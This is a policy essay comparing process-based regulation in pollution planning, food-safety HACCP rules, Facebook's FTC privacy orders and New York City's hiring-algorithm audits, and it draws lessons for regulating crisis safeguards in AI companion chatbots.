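Reporting thresholds can make releases appear to fall by more than they did. Suppose a plant has to report a solvent only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. The workshop uses 11,000 pounds, of which 5,000 evaporate. It fits a lid to the cleaning tank, which cuts evaporation by 1,100 pounds, so it now needs only 9,900 pounds. Its releases have fallen from 5,000 pounds to 3,900, but it no longer has to report them, so a researcher who treats a missing report as zero sees a fall of 5,000. Planning laws are especially likely to produce such exaggerated declines because they aim to reduce chemical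 use.

Bennear examined this problem in *What Do We Really Know* (2008), using data that plants file under the Massachusetts act, and found that reporting thresholds create artificial declines in releases and can cause serious errors in comparisons between plants. The 2007 study's count of reported chemicals is a partial check, since plants that fall below the thresholds report fewer chemicals. But a plant that stops using a chemical also reports one fewer, so the count can't fully distinguish threshold effects from real changes in chemical use.

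States also chose whether to adopt planning laws. Comparing changes over time controls for permanent differences between states, but not for differences that emerge at the same time as the law. Massachusetts had an environmental movement strong enough to threaten chemical bans, and that movement might have pushed companies to clean up even without the law. Coglianese and Nash describe how easily a programme can get credit for earlier progress. Johnston found that many of the improvements made by participants in a voluntary federal scheme for metal finishers had happened before the scheme began in 1998.

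Bui and Kapon tested for this kind of selection in a study of state pollution-prevention programmes generally. They point out that 27 states had adopted a programme before the first reliable inventory figures came out in October 1990, so those figures could not have prompted the decision. They also found no sign in a statistical test that states' choices biased the results, though this does not rule out bias. They estimate that state programmes reduced the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 per cent a year, with larger reductions for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not already regulate.

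This supports Bennear's finding only indirectly, because Bui and Kapon did not code mandatory planning. They coded six other kinds of state programme: technical assistance, education, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. If the states that required plans also sent engineers to help write them, some of the benefit Bennear attributes to planning may have come from the engineers. Another weakness is that 61 per cent of Bui and Kapon's plants have at most one year of data from before their state's programme, because the data start in 1988 and those programmes began in 1989 or earlier.

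One of their results suggests that Bennear's estimate could be too low. Plants reduced their releases when other plants in the same industry had access to advice programmes in other states, presumably because know-how spreads within an industry. The effect was strongest in states that adopted programmes late, where the state's own programme had no detectable effect. If ideas from the plans spread in the same way, some plants in Bennear's comparison group also benefited from laws that did not apply to them.

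The main contrary evidence is *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (Ramirez Harrington, 2013), which studied plants belonging to S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2001. Mandatory planning led these plants to adopt more prevention practices, especially if they already had experience with them, but it did not meaningfully reduce pollution. Ramirez Harrington suggests that plants were choosing practices that improved their public image. Numerical goals did reduce releases, but only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

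The two studies may have reached different results because they cover different kinds of companies. In the model by Coglianese and Lazer, forcing a company to plan helps when it would not have found planning worthwhile on its own. A very large company probably has environmental staff who have already looked for savings, while Bennear's 31,000 plants must include many that had never looked. This explanation is plausible but untested. There is also reason to doubt it because, according to Coglianese and Nash, large companies are better able to run a serious management system, and small ones often lack the capacity to make big improvements.

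Both studies found that required planning increased preventive activity. Bennear's evidence that it also reduced releases is reasonably good for plants in general, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and the result may not hold for the largest companies. Regulators of AI companions should likewise distinguish activity from results, because an operator's report of five new safeguards doesn't show that harm to users has fallen.

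### Would planning work the same way for an AI companion?

The most convincing explanation for Bennear's result is that firms find savings when they plan. The workshop, for example, has to pay for the solvent that evaporates. The New York State Assembly's *Helping Small Businesses Succeed Through Pollution Prevention* (2003) told small firms that they could expect significant savings, often within a year, and found that most owners did not know this. Suppose the lid on the cleaning tank costs $1,500 and saves $2,200 of solvent a year. The owner will buy it after learning of the saving from the plan, even though the law doesn't require it. But if replacing the whole process costs $400,000 and saves $20,000 a year, the owner won't do it, even if the plan proposes it. Coglianese and Nash report a discussion among specialists, many of whom thought that the biggest environmental gains needed this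 sort of investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would produce either.

A companion operator's crisis filter might miss despair that a user voices through a character. That flaw can resemble the missing lid, since it may be cheap to fix once somebody notices. Reducing users' dependence is more like replacing the whole process if the operator earns money from advertising or charges by the message, and the operator will learn from a plan only how much revenue it would lose.

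Flat subscriptions may be an exception, since the operator pays for the computing behind every message but earns nothing extra from it. If a heavy user pays $20 a month and their messages cost $6 to answer, the operator keeps $14. If a limit on late-night use reduced the computing cost to $4, the operator would keep $16 from each heavy user who stayed, and would earn more overall if fewer than one in eight cancelled. An operator that has never tried such a limit doesn't know whether it would increase profit, so a duty to investigate could help users at no cost to the company. But if one in five cancelled during a trial, the operator would have a well-documented reason to drop the idea.

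Plans also direct managers' attention. The Massachusetts law requires a senior manager's signature, which a companion law could easily copy. Numbers can have a similar effect. Coglianese and Nash write that after the release inventory first appeared, some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters, and their firms began setting goals and training staff. Executives at companion companies already know from lawsuits that some users are suicidal. They may not know what share of those users their filter misses, and a plan will bring that to their attention only if it has to include an estimate.

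But writing the estimate down carries a legal risk. According to a research summary published by the EPA, the federal environmental agency, firms that produce hazardous waste need information to manage it, but others could use that information against them in court. About half the states responded with laws that let firms keep environmental audits confidential. A companion operator facing claims from bereaved families has the same reason not to record that its filter fails. Confidentiality would make the operator more willing to look for failures, but could also keep the findings from the families.

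Publicity may have helped as well. In *Policy instruments for reducing toxic releases*, O'Toole, Yu and colleagues found that state information programmes seemed to matter more than enforcement or direct regulation. Publicity alone can't explain Bennear's result, because the national inventory named plants in every state, but an embarrassed manager could use a plan to decide what to do next. AI companions have no equally clear figure to publicise. A pound of a given solvent is the same at every plant, but each companion operator decides how strong a sign of danger must be before its filter counts it. An operator that requires stronger signs will report fewer users in crisis, much as the workshop's emissions disappeared from the register when it dropped below the threshold. California's published counts of crisis referrals could be distorted in the same way.

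The inventory also let Bennear compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not. A similar study of companion laws will be difficult. Colorado's reports, for instance, will begin only when its law takes effect, so they will contain no earlier figures. Large operators will probably also use the same safeguards in every state, which would leave researchers without an unregulated group for comparison.

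## Food hazard plans and the product tests behind them

US food safety law also requires companies to write plans. Unlike the Massachusetts pollution plans, a food plan contains measurable limits that the company must meet whenever it operates. The method, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), originated in the US space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. Federal agencies issued HACCP rules for seafood in 1995, meat and poultry in 1996 and juice in 2001.

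### A plan for apple juice

A HACCP plan starts with a hazard analysis, in which the company lists the biological, chemical and physical dangers at each step of production. The Food and Drug Administration's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004) includes an example for a plant that bottles refrigerated apple juice. Incoming apples may carry the bacterium E. coli O157:H7 or the parasite Cryptosporidium, damaged apples may contain a mould toxin called patulin, and worn grinder blades can shed metal. The company may dismiss a hazard as unlikely, but it has to give a reason. In the example, the plant dismisses bacteria in the wash water because its sanitation procedures already cover water quality.

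Next, the company chooses its critical control points, the steps that must be controlled to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The example has four: accepting apples only with a supplier's guarantee that none had fallen from the tree, removing damaged fruit, screening out metal, and pasteurising the juice. Grinding is not a critical control point, even though the metal comes from that step, because the later screening catches the fragments.

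The plan then sets out what staff must do at each control point. For the pasteuriser, it works like this:

- The critical limit is at least 160°F (71°C) for 6 seconds.
- For monitoring, an instrument records the temperature continuously and the operator checks it every hour. Once a day the operator also checks the pump setting, which determines how long the juice stays hot.
- If juice misses the limit, the operator holds it back and adjusts the pasteuriser. The plant then treats the juice again, destroys it or sends it to a non-food use.
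- For verification, staff compare the recorder with a mercury thermometer every day, calibrate that thermometer every year and test the pump's flow every month.
- The records include the operator's log, the temperature chart and the results of those checks. Someone reviews them within a week, and government inspectors may read and copy them.

At least once a year, and after any change that could affect the hazards, a trained person must also confirm that the plan would still work if everyone followed it.

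The limit of 160°F for 6 seconds is one way to satisfy a federal requirement. Under eCFR's *Process controls*, the current text of the regulation, juice makers must achieve at least a "5 log" reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur, which means dividing its numbers by 10⁵, or 100,000. Juice that started with 1,000 such bacteria per litre would end with 0.01 per litre, or one in every 100 litres. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of bacteria in each second, so

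log reduction = t / D,

where t is the time the juice stays hot and D is the time it takes to kill nine-tenths of the bacteria. If 6 seconds gives exactly five logs, D is 1.2 seconds. A pump running 25 per cent too fast would heat the juice for only 4.8 seconds. That gives four logs and leaves ten times as many survivors, even though the temperature chart looks perfect.

The juice rule therefore contains an outcome standard. A company may use another treatment if it shows that the treatment achieves the five-log reduction. It doesn't usually have to test the finished juice, but citrus processors that disinfect the peel instead of treating the juice must regularly test their product for E. coli.

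Before this rule, the FDA relied on a warning label, required from 1998, that told buyers of untreated juice about the risk. Once the HACCP rule applied to a company, it could no longer sell untreated juice just by labeling it, except for shops that make juice and sell it directly to consumers. The notices in companion laws telling users they are talking to an AI are similar to that label, but those laws have no equivalent of the five-log requirement.

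### Did the juice rule prevent illness?

The main evidence is favourable. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and concludes that its benefits compare well with its cost. The study used illness and outbreak data that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from 1998 to 2008. Like Bennear's study of factories, it compared changes under the rule with changes in a group outside it. Coglianese and Crum cite both studies as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk.

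Minor and Parrett's estimate is surprisingly large. Vojdani et al. (2008) counted 21 outbreaks from juice between 1995 and 2005, with 1,366 reported illnesses. Even if all of them had occurred in the seven years before the rule first took effect, the average would be only about 195 a year. The estimate could still be right if it allows for unreported cases, covers more products, or reflects a comparison group in which illness was rising. But the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

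The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*. Minor and Parrett estimate that this comes to between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness prevented, which is high for a few days of stomach illness but not for the kidney failure that E. coli O157:H7 can cause in children. Much of the work is record-keeping. PolicyRisk's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Juice Safety Paperwork* (2026) gives the FDA's current estimate as 461,426 hours a year, or about 230 full-time jobs, with more than 21 million monitoring records.

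It is less clear which part of the rule deserves the credit. The Mercatus Center's critique argues that "the solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." The food processors' trade association made a similar point when the rule came out. Just Food reported that it had urged the FDA to require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment for all juice, which it thought would work better than HACCP principles alone. The plan has some value of its own, because a pasteuriser doesn't remove metal and can fail if its thermometer is faulty. But companies had to adopt the plan and the five-log treatment together, so Minor and Parrett's comparison cannot separate their effects. The result is good evidence for a process rule that includes a numerical limit, but only weak evidence for planning alone.

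### The meat and poultry rule

Raw meat has no equivalent of pasteurisation. A slaughterhouse can wash and chill a carcass, but the meat it ships may still carry live bacteria, and the plant relies on the cook to kill them. When the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, required HACCP plans in 1996, it also decided that its own staff would sample the finished product from each plant and test it for Salmonella.

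FSIS based the pass mark on how common Salmonella was nationally. For ground beef, the limit was 7.5 per cent of samples. In practice, a plant passed if no more than five samples in a set of 53 tested positive, as The National Provisioner's *Changes to Salmonella testing for raw beef* explains. If a plant failed three sets in a row, FSIS could suspend inspection. This would close the plant, because companies cannot legally sell meat that inspectors have not passed.

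Allowing five positives and three attempts protected plants from bad luck. If exactly 7.5 per cent of a plant's meat carries Salmonella, the chance of passing one set is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(53, k) × 0.075ᵏ × 0.925⁵³⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5,

or about 80 per cent. The chance of failing three times running is less than 1 per cent. A plant with a true rate of 20 per cent or more would fail almost every set.

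The best early result comes from a Department of Agriculture study, which estimated that the rule prevented 190,000 cases of Salmonella poisoning from broiler chickens in the late 1990s (Food Safety News, *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken*, 2012). Earlier research had found that Salmonella in broilers fell by more than half. The department's study compared years before and after the rule, so it is hard to separate the rule's effect from other changes in the same period. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) attributes the safety of US meat to a combination of process rules, performance rules and managers' own decisions.

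Hazard plans cost small plants much more per pound of meat. A national survey by Ollinger, Moore and Chandran put the cost at 0.7 cents a pound, while Hooker, Nayga and Siebert found costs of 2 to 20 cents at small and very small plants in Texas. We would expect this difference if writing a plan and training staff cost about the same at any scale. Small operators of AI companions would probably face the same disadvantage.

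Later results for poultry are disappointing. FSIS sampling reduced the share of poultry products with Salmonella but did not reduce illness, according to Food Safety Magazine. PolicyRisk's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help* reports that the decline in contamination also stalled between 2021 and 2024. Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* cites FSIS estimates of 125,000 illnesses a year from chicken and almost 43,000 from turkey.

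A likely reason is that the test only records whether Salmonella is present. A trace of a mild strain counts the same as a heavy dose of a dangerous one, so a plant can improve its score by removing the bacteria least likely to make anyone ill. In August 2026, farming advocates warned that US poultry increasingly carried the strains most likely to cause illness and death (SEJ, *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry*, 2026). A companion operator could produce the same pattern by improving its filter only on plain statements such as "I want to die". Its detection rate would rise, but the filter would still miss users who hide their intentions, and they may be in greater danger.

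### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a meat-grinding company in Texas, introduced its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing that November and found Salmonella in 47 per cent of samples. In the second round the following spring, it found Salmonella in 20.8 per cent. The company replied that its own tests of parallel samples had found 7.5 per cent, exactly the limit. During the third round, FSIS concluded that Supreme would fail again and prepared to withdraw its inspectors. Supreme sued on the day they were due to leave.

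The company won in the Fifth Circuit. *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001) depended on one word in the meat inspection statute, which lets the department reject meat from insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The judges took this to mean that something harmful must happen to the meat inside the plant. Supreme said the beef trimmings it bought already carried more Salmonella than other cuts, and the department did not dispute this. FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it couldn't tell how much of the contamination had come in with the trimmings. The judges also reasoned that Salmonella doesn't make raw meat injurious to health under the statute, since normal cooking kills it.

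The court objected that this standard in effect regulated which raw materials a company bought, which the statute gave the department no power to do. It did not forbid every test of a finished product. It also left in place the duty to have a HACCP plan, but Supreme had a plan when almost half of its samples were positive.

### Salmonella rules since 2001

The appeals court ruling took away USDA's power to close a plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit, as CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. FSIS kept testing and used the results as a sign of how well a plant controlled its process. By 2013, a plant that failed could usually expect a food safety assessment, according to The National Provisioner. FSIS acknowledged in 2019 that it could no longer fully enforce the standards directly.

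FSIS then proposed a stricter Salmonella test for large producers of ground beef, allowing no more than two positives in 48 samples over a year, and planned to list each plant publicly online as "meeting" or "not meeting" the standard, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FSIS Proposes Updated and New Salmonella Performance Standards for Ground Beef*. A plant with exactly 7.5 per cent of its samples testing positive, the old limit, would pass the new test less than a third of the time.

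The government also sets a limit when it buys food. The Agricultural Marketing Service, which buys food for federal programmes, tests ground beef from its contractors for Salmonella. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 27 of 2,509 batches were positive, according to its figures. One contractor produced a third of the batches and 25 of the 27 positives, while the largest contractor had one positive in 1,119. Federal law requires both to have a HACCP plan, so a buyer could not have known from the plan alone which to choose.

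For poultry, FSIS tried to restore an enforceable limit. In August 2024 it proposed to treat raw chicken and turkey products as adulterated, which would make them illegal to sell, if they contained certain levels and types of Salmonella (FSIS, 2025). It withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after receiving more than 7,000 comments. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* reports that some comments questioned the agency's legal authority to set standards for finished products. The administration had abolished two of the department's food safety advisory committees in March.

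No replacement has emerged in 2026. At a public meeting in January, FSIS asked for ideas on standards that would account for the type and quantity of Salmonella, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Hosts Salmonella Showdown for Poultry Producers*. In June it announced a voluntary pilot, described in The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Participating plants can measure Salmonella throughout their process or add a proven control point to their HACCP plans, and may ask to sample less often. The pilot may produce better data, but it moves away from testing every plant against a common limit.

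The USDA now considers some Salmonella tests that it had approved for chicken products unsatisfactory because they produce false positives, and Consumer Reports wants it to release the details (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing for chicken*). A regulator that tests chatbots will need to know its test's error rate before it penalises anyone.

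### A hazard plan for a companion chatbot

Most parts of a food hazard plan have a reasonable equivalent for handling an AI companion user in crisis. New York requires very few of these equivalents, and Colorado's draft rules from August 2026 require more.

| Part of the food system | Equivalent for a chatbot | New York | Colorado's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of ways the chatbot could miss or worsen a crisis | No | Partly, through reports on failures |
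| Critical control point | A filter that checks messages and triggers a crisis referral | Yes | Yes |
| Critical limit | A minimum detection rate and maximum false alarm rate | No | No |
| Monitoring | A continuous record that the filter is working | No | Partly, through annual figures |
| Correction | Follow-up of missed cases and repair of the filter | No | Partly; operators must explain how they handle failures |
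| Verification | New tests after each model update | No | Only as a factor in judging safeguards for minors |
| Records | Logs that the regulator can inspect | No | Yes, on demand |
| Government product test | Test conversations that the regulator runs itself | No | No, but the state may demand a demonstration |
| Inspectors on site | Permanent access to the running system | No | No |

Some of these equivalents work less well than the originals. A juice plant can hold back a bad batch, but a chatbot's reply reaches the user within seconds, so the filter has to run before the reply appears. An operator that discovers a missed case can still contact the user, though. Monitoring is also harder, because a thermometer shows immediately that juice is too cool, while a filter that misses someone in danger logs no alert. The operator therefore has to sample unflagged conversations to find the filter's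 misses.

The critical limit is the most important missing element and the hardest to supply. Scientists know how heat affects bacteria, so a plant can rely on a 160°F limit. Nobody has established a similar relationship between a filter's settings and harm to users. In this respect a companion chatbot is more like raw chicken than pasteurised juice, and the poultry results suggest that a better score may not mean fewer injuries.

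A regulator could still set a limit as FSIS did, by measuring what the industry already achieves and requiring every operator to do at least that well. The variety of uses that Coglianese and Crum emphasise need not prevent this, because FSIS tested meat for one common pathogen rather than every danger. A regulator of companions could likewise choose one situation, such as a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. If the test used 53 independent conversations and allowed five misses, a chatbot that misses 7.5 per cent of such users would pass about four times in five, while one that misses 20.8 per cent would pass about once in 40 attempts. Detecting a change in suicide deaths, by contrast, would require a sample of millions of users. However, scripted conversations might not represent real ones, and a good score on suicide would provide no evidence about dependence.

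Legislators would also have to give the regulator clear authority to set a pass mark. Colorado's attorney general can require operators to report metrics, but may not be able to punish them for bad results. Companion operators could also make Supreme Beef's argument about raw materials, since many small ones build on another company's model and could say the fault was already in it. A statute can prevent that defence by making the operator responsible for the replies its users receive, whoever trained the model.

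## Two process rules for technology firms: Facebook's privacy programme and New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

Unlike the juice rule, which required every plant to reach the same number, two well-documented process rules for technology firms set no such number. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Both cases are closer to AI companions than factories are, because they involve software that companies change often and outsiders can't easily inspect.

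### The 2012 order

The FTC's complaint, printed with the order in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions Volume 154* (2012), accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook had told users that outside apps would see only the information they needed to work. But in many cases, an app as simple as a television quiz could see a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo the user had uploaded. Facebook also charged developers up to $375 to apply for a "Verified Apps" badge, which supposedly showed that an app had passed a detailed review. About 254 apps received the badge, but according to the complaint, Facebook did no more to check their security than it did for any other app.

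The FTC could not fine Facebook for any of this. The FTC (2012) explained to a commenter who wanted a penalty that it could seek fines only if Facebook later broke the order. The fine would be up to $16,000 per violation.

The order is a nearly complete example of management-based regulation. Facebook had to put someone in charge of a privacy programme, identify "reasonably foreseeable, material risks" to users' information, and design controls against them. It also had to test the controls regularly and adjust the programme based on the results. The order covered all four steps of the plan-do-check-act cycle for at least 20 years, whereas New York's AI companion law covers perhaps one and a half.

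The order also contained some fixed rules. Facebook could not misrepresent how private users' information was, and it needed a user's consent before sharing information more widely than that user's settings allowed. But the consent rule made an exception for sharing that another authorised user started, if it stayed roughly within the settings. If Ana could see Ben's profile and installed a quiz, the quiz might collect Ben's details without asking him. Commissioner Rosch voted against the order, partly over the extent to which it would cover outside apps. The majority replied that the ban on misrepresentation affected virtually everything Facebook did.

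### What the assessors checked

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. Under the order, each assessment had to describe the privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. The order had no instructions for an assessor who couldn't certify this. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

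Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine "assertions" defined its programme and that 61 controls supported them. The controls included training for new employees, security measures, and an annual "Privacy Summit" at which staff reviewed the company's list of risks. An assessor can confirm from minutes and training records that the summit and the training took place, but those records don't show where users' information went. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that these assessments are weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because the assessor can start from management's statements about its programme.

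The Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how much such an assessment could miss. In 2014 a quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected information about the people who installed it and about their friends. Its developer broke Facebook's rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, most of whom had never installed the app.

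Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The collection therefore fell within PwC's assessment for February 2013 to February 2015, and the discovery within the next one, which ran to February 2017. PwC found Facebook's controls sufficiently effective in both. It had reached the same conclusion in its first assessment, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

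PwC could have missed the collection even if it did everything the order required, because Facebook still allowed apps to gather friends' data when the quiz did so, and the developer sold the data outside Facebook's systems. Missing the 2015 discovery is harder to excuse. An assessor that asked for a list of known misuses, or followed a sample of data to the developers who received it, would have had a good chance of learning about the sale. But the order did not require Facebook to report such an incident to anyone, only to keep documents that called its compliance into question and produce them if the FTC asked.

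FTC staff did read the assessments, and in 2015 and again in 2017 they asked how the assessments treated companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and explained that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. During 2015 Facebook added a control for acquisitions. The FTC's question may have prompted that change, but the published letters don't establish this.

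For a decade, some device makers could retrieve information about Facebook users' friends, including friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. The FTC also had an early warning about this, since PwC's first assessment, in 2013, included a caveat about device makers, according to MLex. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

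### The 2019 order and the $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The penalty was about 9 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue, and roughly 900 times the most that New York could collect for a single year-long violation of its AI companion law. The FTC alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their data, and that its response to apps that broke its rules often depended on how much money the developer brought in. The FTC could seek a penalty only because of the 2012 order, so the order had a financial effect even though the assessments had failed to reveal the problem.

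A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new order changed both the programme and the way outsiders check it:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert.
- The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it.
- Facebook must assess and document the privacy risks of each new or changed product before release.
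- If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it to the FTC within 30 days.
- Facebook's chief executive must personally certify compliance and can face penalties for a false certificate.

In 2012 the programme also had to be "reasonably designed" to protect information. Under the 2020 order, Facebook must maintain a programme that "protects" it, according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*. The new wording is closer to an outcome standard, but it sets no level of protection that Facebook must reach.

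The first assessment under the new order, which covered the six months from 25 October 2020 according to the cover letter from Facebook (2021), was much more critical. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported that the consulting firm Protiviti called the programme "appropriately comprehensive" but found "substantial" shortfalls. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) points out that the assessor had to "identify any gaps or weaknesses". This change of instructions probably explains much of the difference from PwC's reports, though the assessor and the programme were also new.

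It is less clear whether Facebook's treatment of users' data improved. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the released copy blacked out the full explanation of the gaps, and even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply and proposed tightening the order again. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had met every requirement and assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure. As with the factories that reported new pollution-prevention practices, this effort does not measure the result. The dispute also concerned whether the FTC could modify the order at all, and the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a Commission decision on that point.

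Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the 2019 settlement because it did not change the business model that he believed had led to the violations. Coglianese and Lazer use M for a company's net gain from carrying out its plan. For Facebook, M was still negative for any control that would reduce the profitable use of personal data.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance by studying employment discrimination, and set it out most fully in *Working Law* (2016). US civil rights law banned discrimination but left much unclear about how employers should prevent it. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm as good practice. Judges increasingly treated the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer had complied,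 often without checking closely whether they worked. An employee who had been harassed might lose a case because she had not used the grievance procedure, even if her colleagues knew that complaining would ruin her career.

By this stage, companies have helped to decide what the law means, which Edelman calls "legal endogeneity". The theory does not require anyone to act in bad faith, and Edelman accepts that a symbolic structure can also be effective. For example, a company may open a grievance office for appearances but hire someone who takes complaints seriously.

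Ari Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applied the theory to privacy. Privacy rules often demand "reasonable" measures, and companies' compliance staff and the vendors that sell them compliance software decide what that means in practice. Waldman argues that they tend to focus on the company's legal risk and neglect the risk to users. They produce policies, impact assessments and audit reports, which regulators may accept as evidence that users are protected.

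Facebook's history fits much of Edelman's account. The Verified Apps badge, as the FTC described it, was purely symbolic. The 61 controls were presumably more than that, but the FTC could learn little from PwC's certificates about what apps did with people's data. The FTC's eventual response fits less well, because in Edelman's account courts come to defer to the company's procedures. The FTC rejected Facebook's procedures and obtained a record penalty, but only after journalists had exposed the problem in 2018.

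There is also evidence that compliance systems can change conduct. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they found that businesses with formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, although managers' values and available resources also mattered. Their earlier article, *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), found that many firms had only partially implemented their systems, but contact with the regulator's enforcement staff led them to implement more. The businesses were reporting on themselves, so some of the improvement may be symbolic too.

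Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide stronger evidence about oversight from US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

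Those findings suggest that Facebook's first programme was unlikely to succeed. The company adopted it to settle charges that it had repeatedly misled users, and the FTC relied mostly on assessments that Facebook commissioned. The comparison is imperfect because Short and Toffel studied voluntary commitments, whereas Facebook was under a binding order. But their result still gives regulators of AI companions a reason to fund regular inspections, even if they can already impose large fines.

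### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion and plays a large enough part in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

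The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and continue to use the tool. An employer that uses the tool without an audit faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day.

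Other discrimination laws still apply, so a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected candidate sue or prompt a federal investigation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the city's law, calculates that the penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and the study argues that an employer's lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish a bad result.

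The audits measure something about the tool's effects, which PwC's assessments of Facebook largely did not. But a good impact ratio can conceal discrimination. Employers may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the published audits in the study omitted a fifth of impact ratios for this reason. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

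This could happen when an audit averages across jobs. Suppose a tool screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. It selects 30 Black and 50 white applicants for an engineering job, a ratio of 0.6, and the reverse for a support job. An audit that combines the jobs would find 80 selected from each group, a perfect ratio of 1.0. An AI companion's overall detection rate could hide weak spots in the same way.

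### Searching for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for evidence that the employers were following the law. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a diligent applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

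The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer needs no audit if it doesn't use a covered tool. Outsiders can't easily tell which employers use one, so the number that should have posted audits is unknown. If 200 of the 267 employers used covered tools, 14 audits would mean that 7 per cent complied, but if only 20 did, the rate would be 70 per cent. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this inability to tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or exempt from it.

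Employers largely decide for themselves whether their hiring tools need an audit. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could use the same software and give its score the same 40 per cent weight in choosing whom to interview, yet only one would need an audit. If the first gives 30 per cent each to education and experience, the law applies. If the second gives 41 per cent to a recruiter's rating and 19 per cent to experience, it is exempt as long as the score never overrules the recruiter.

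Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. AI companion laws that exempt products based on how a company designs or markets them also leave room for companies to decide that their own products are exempt.

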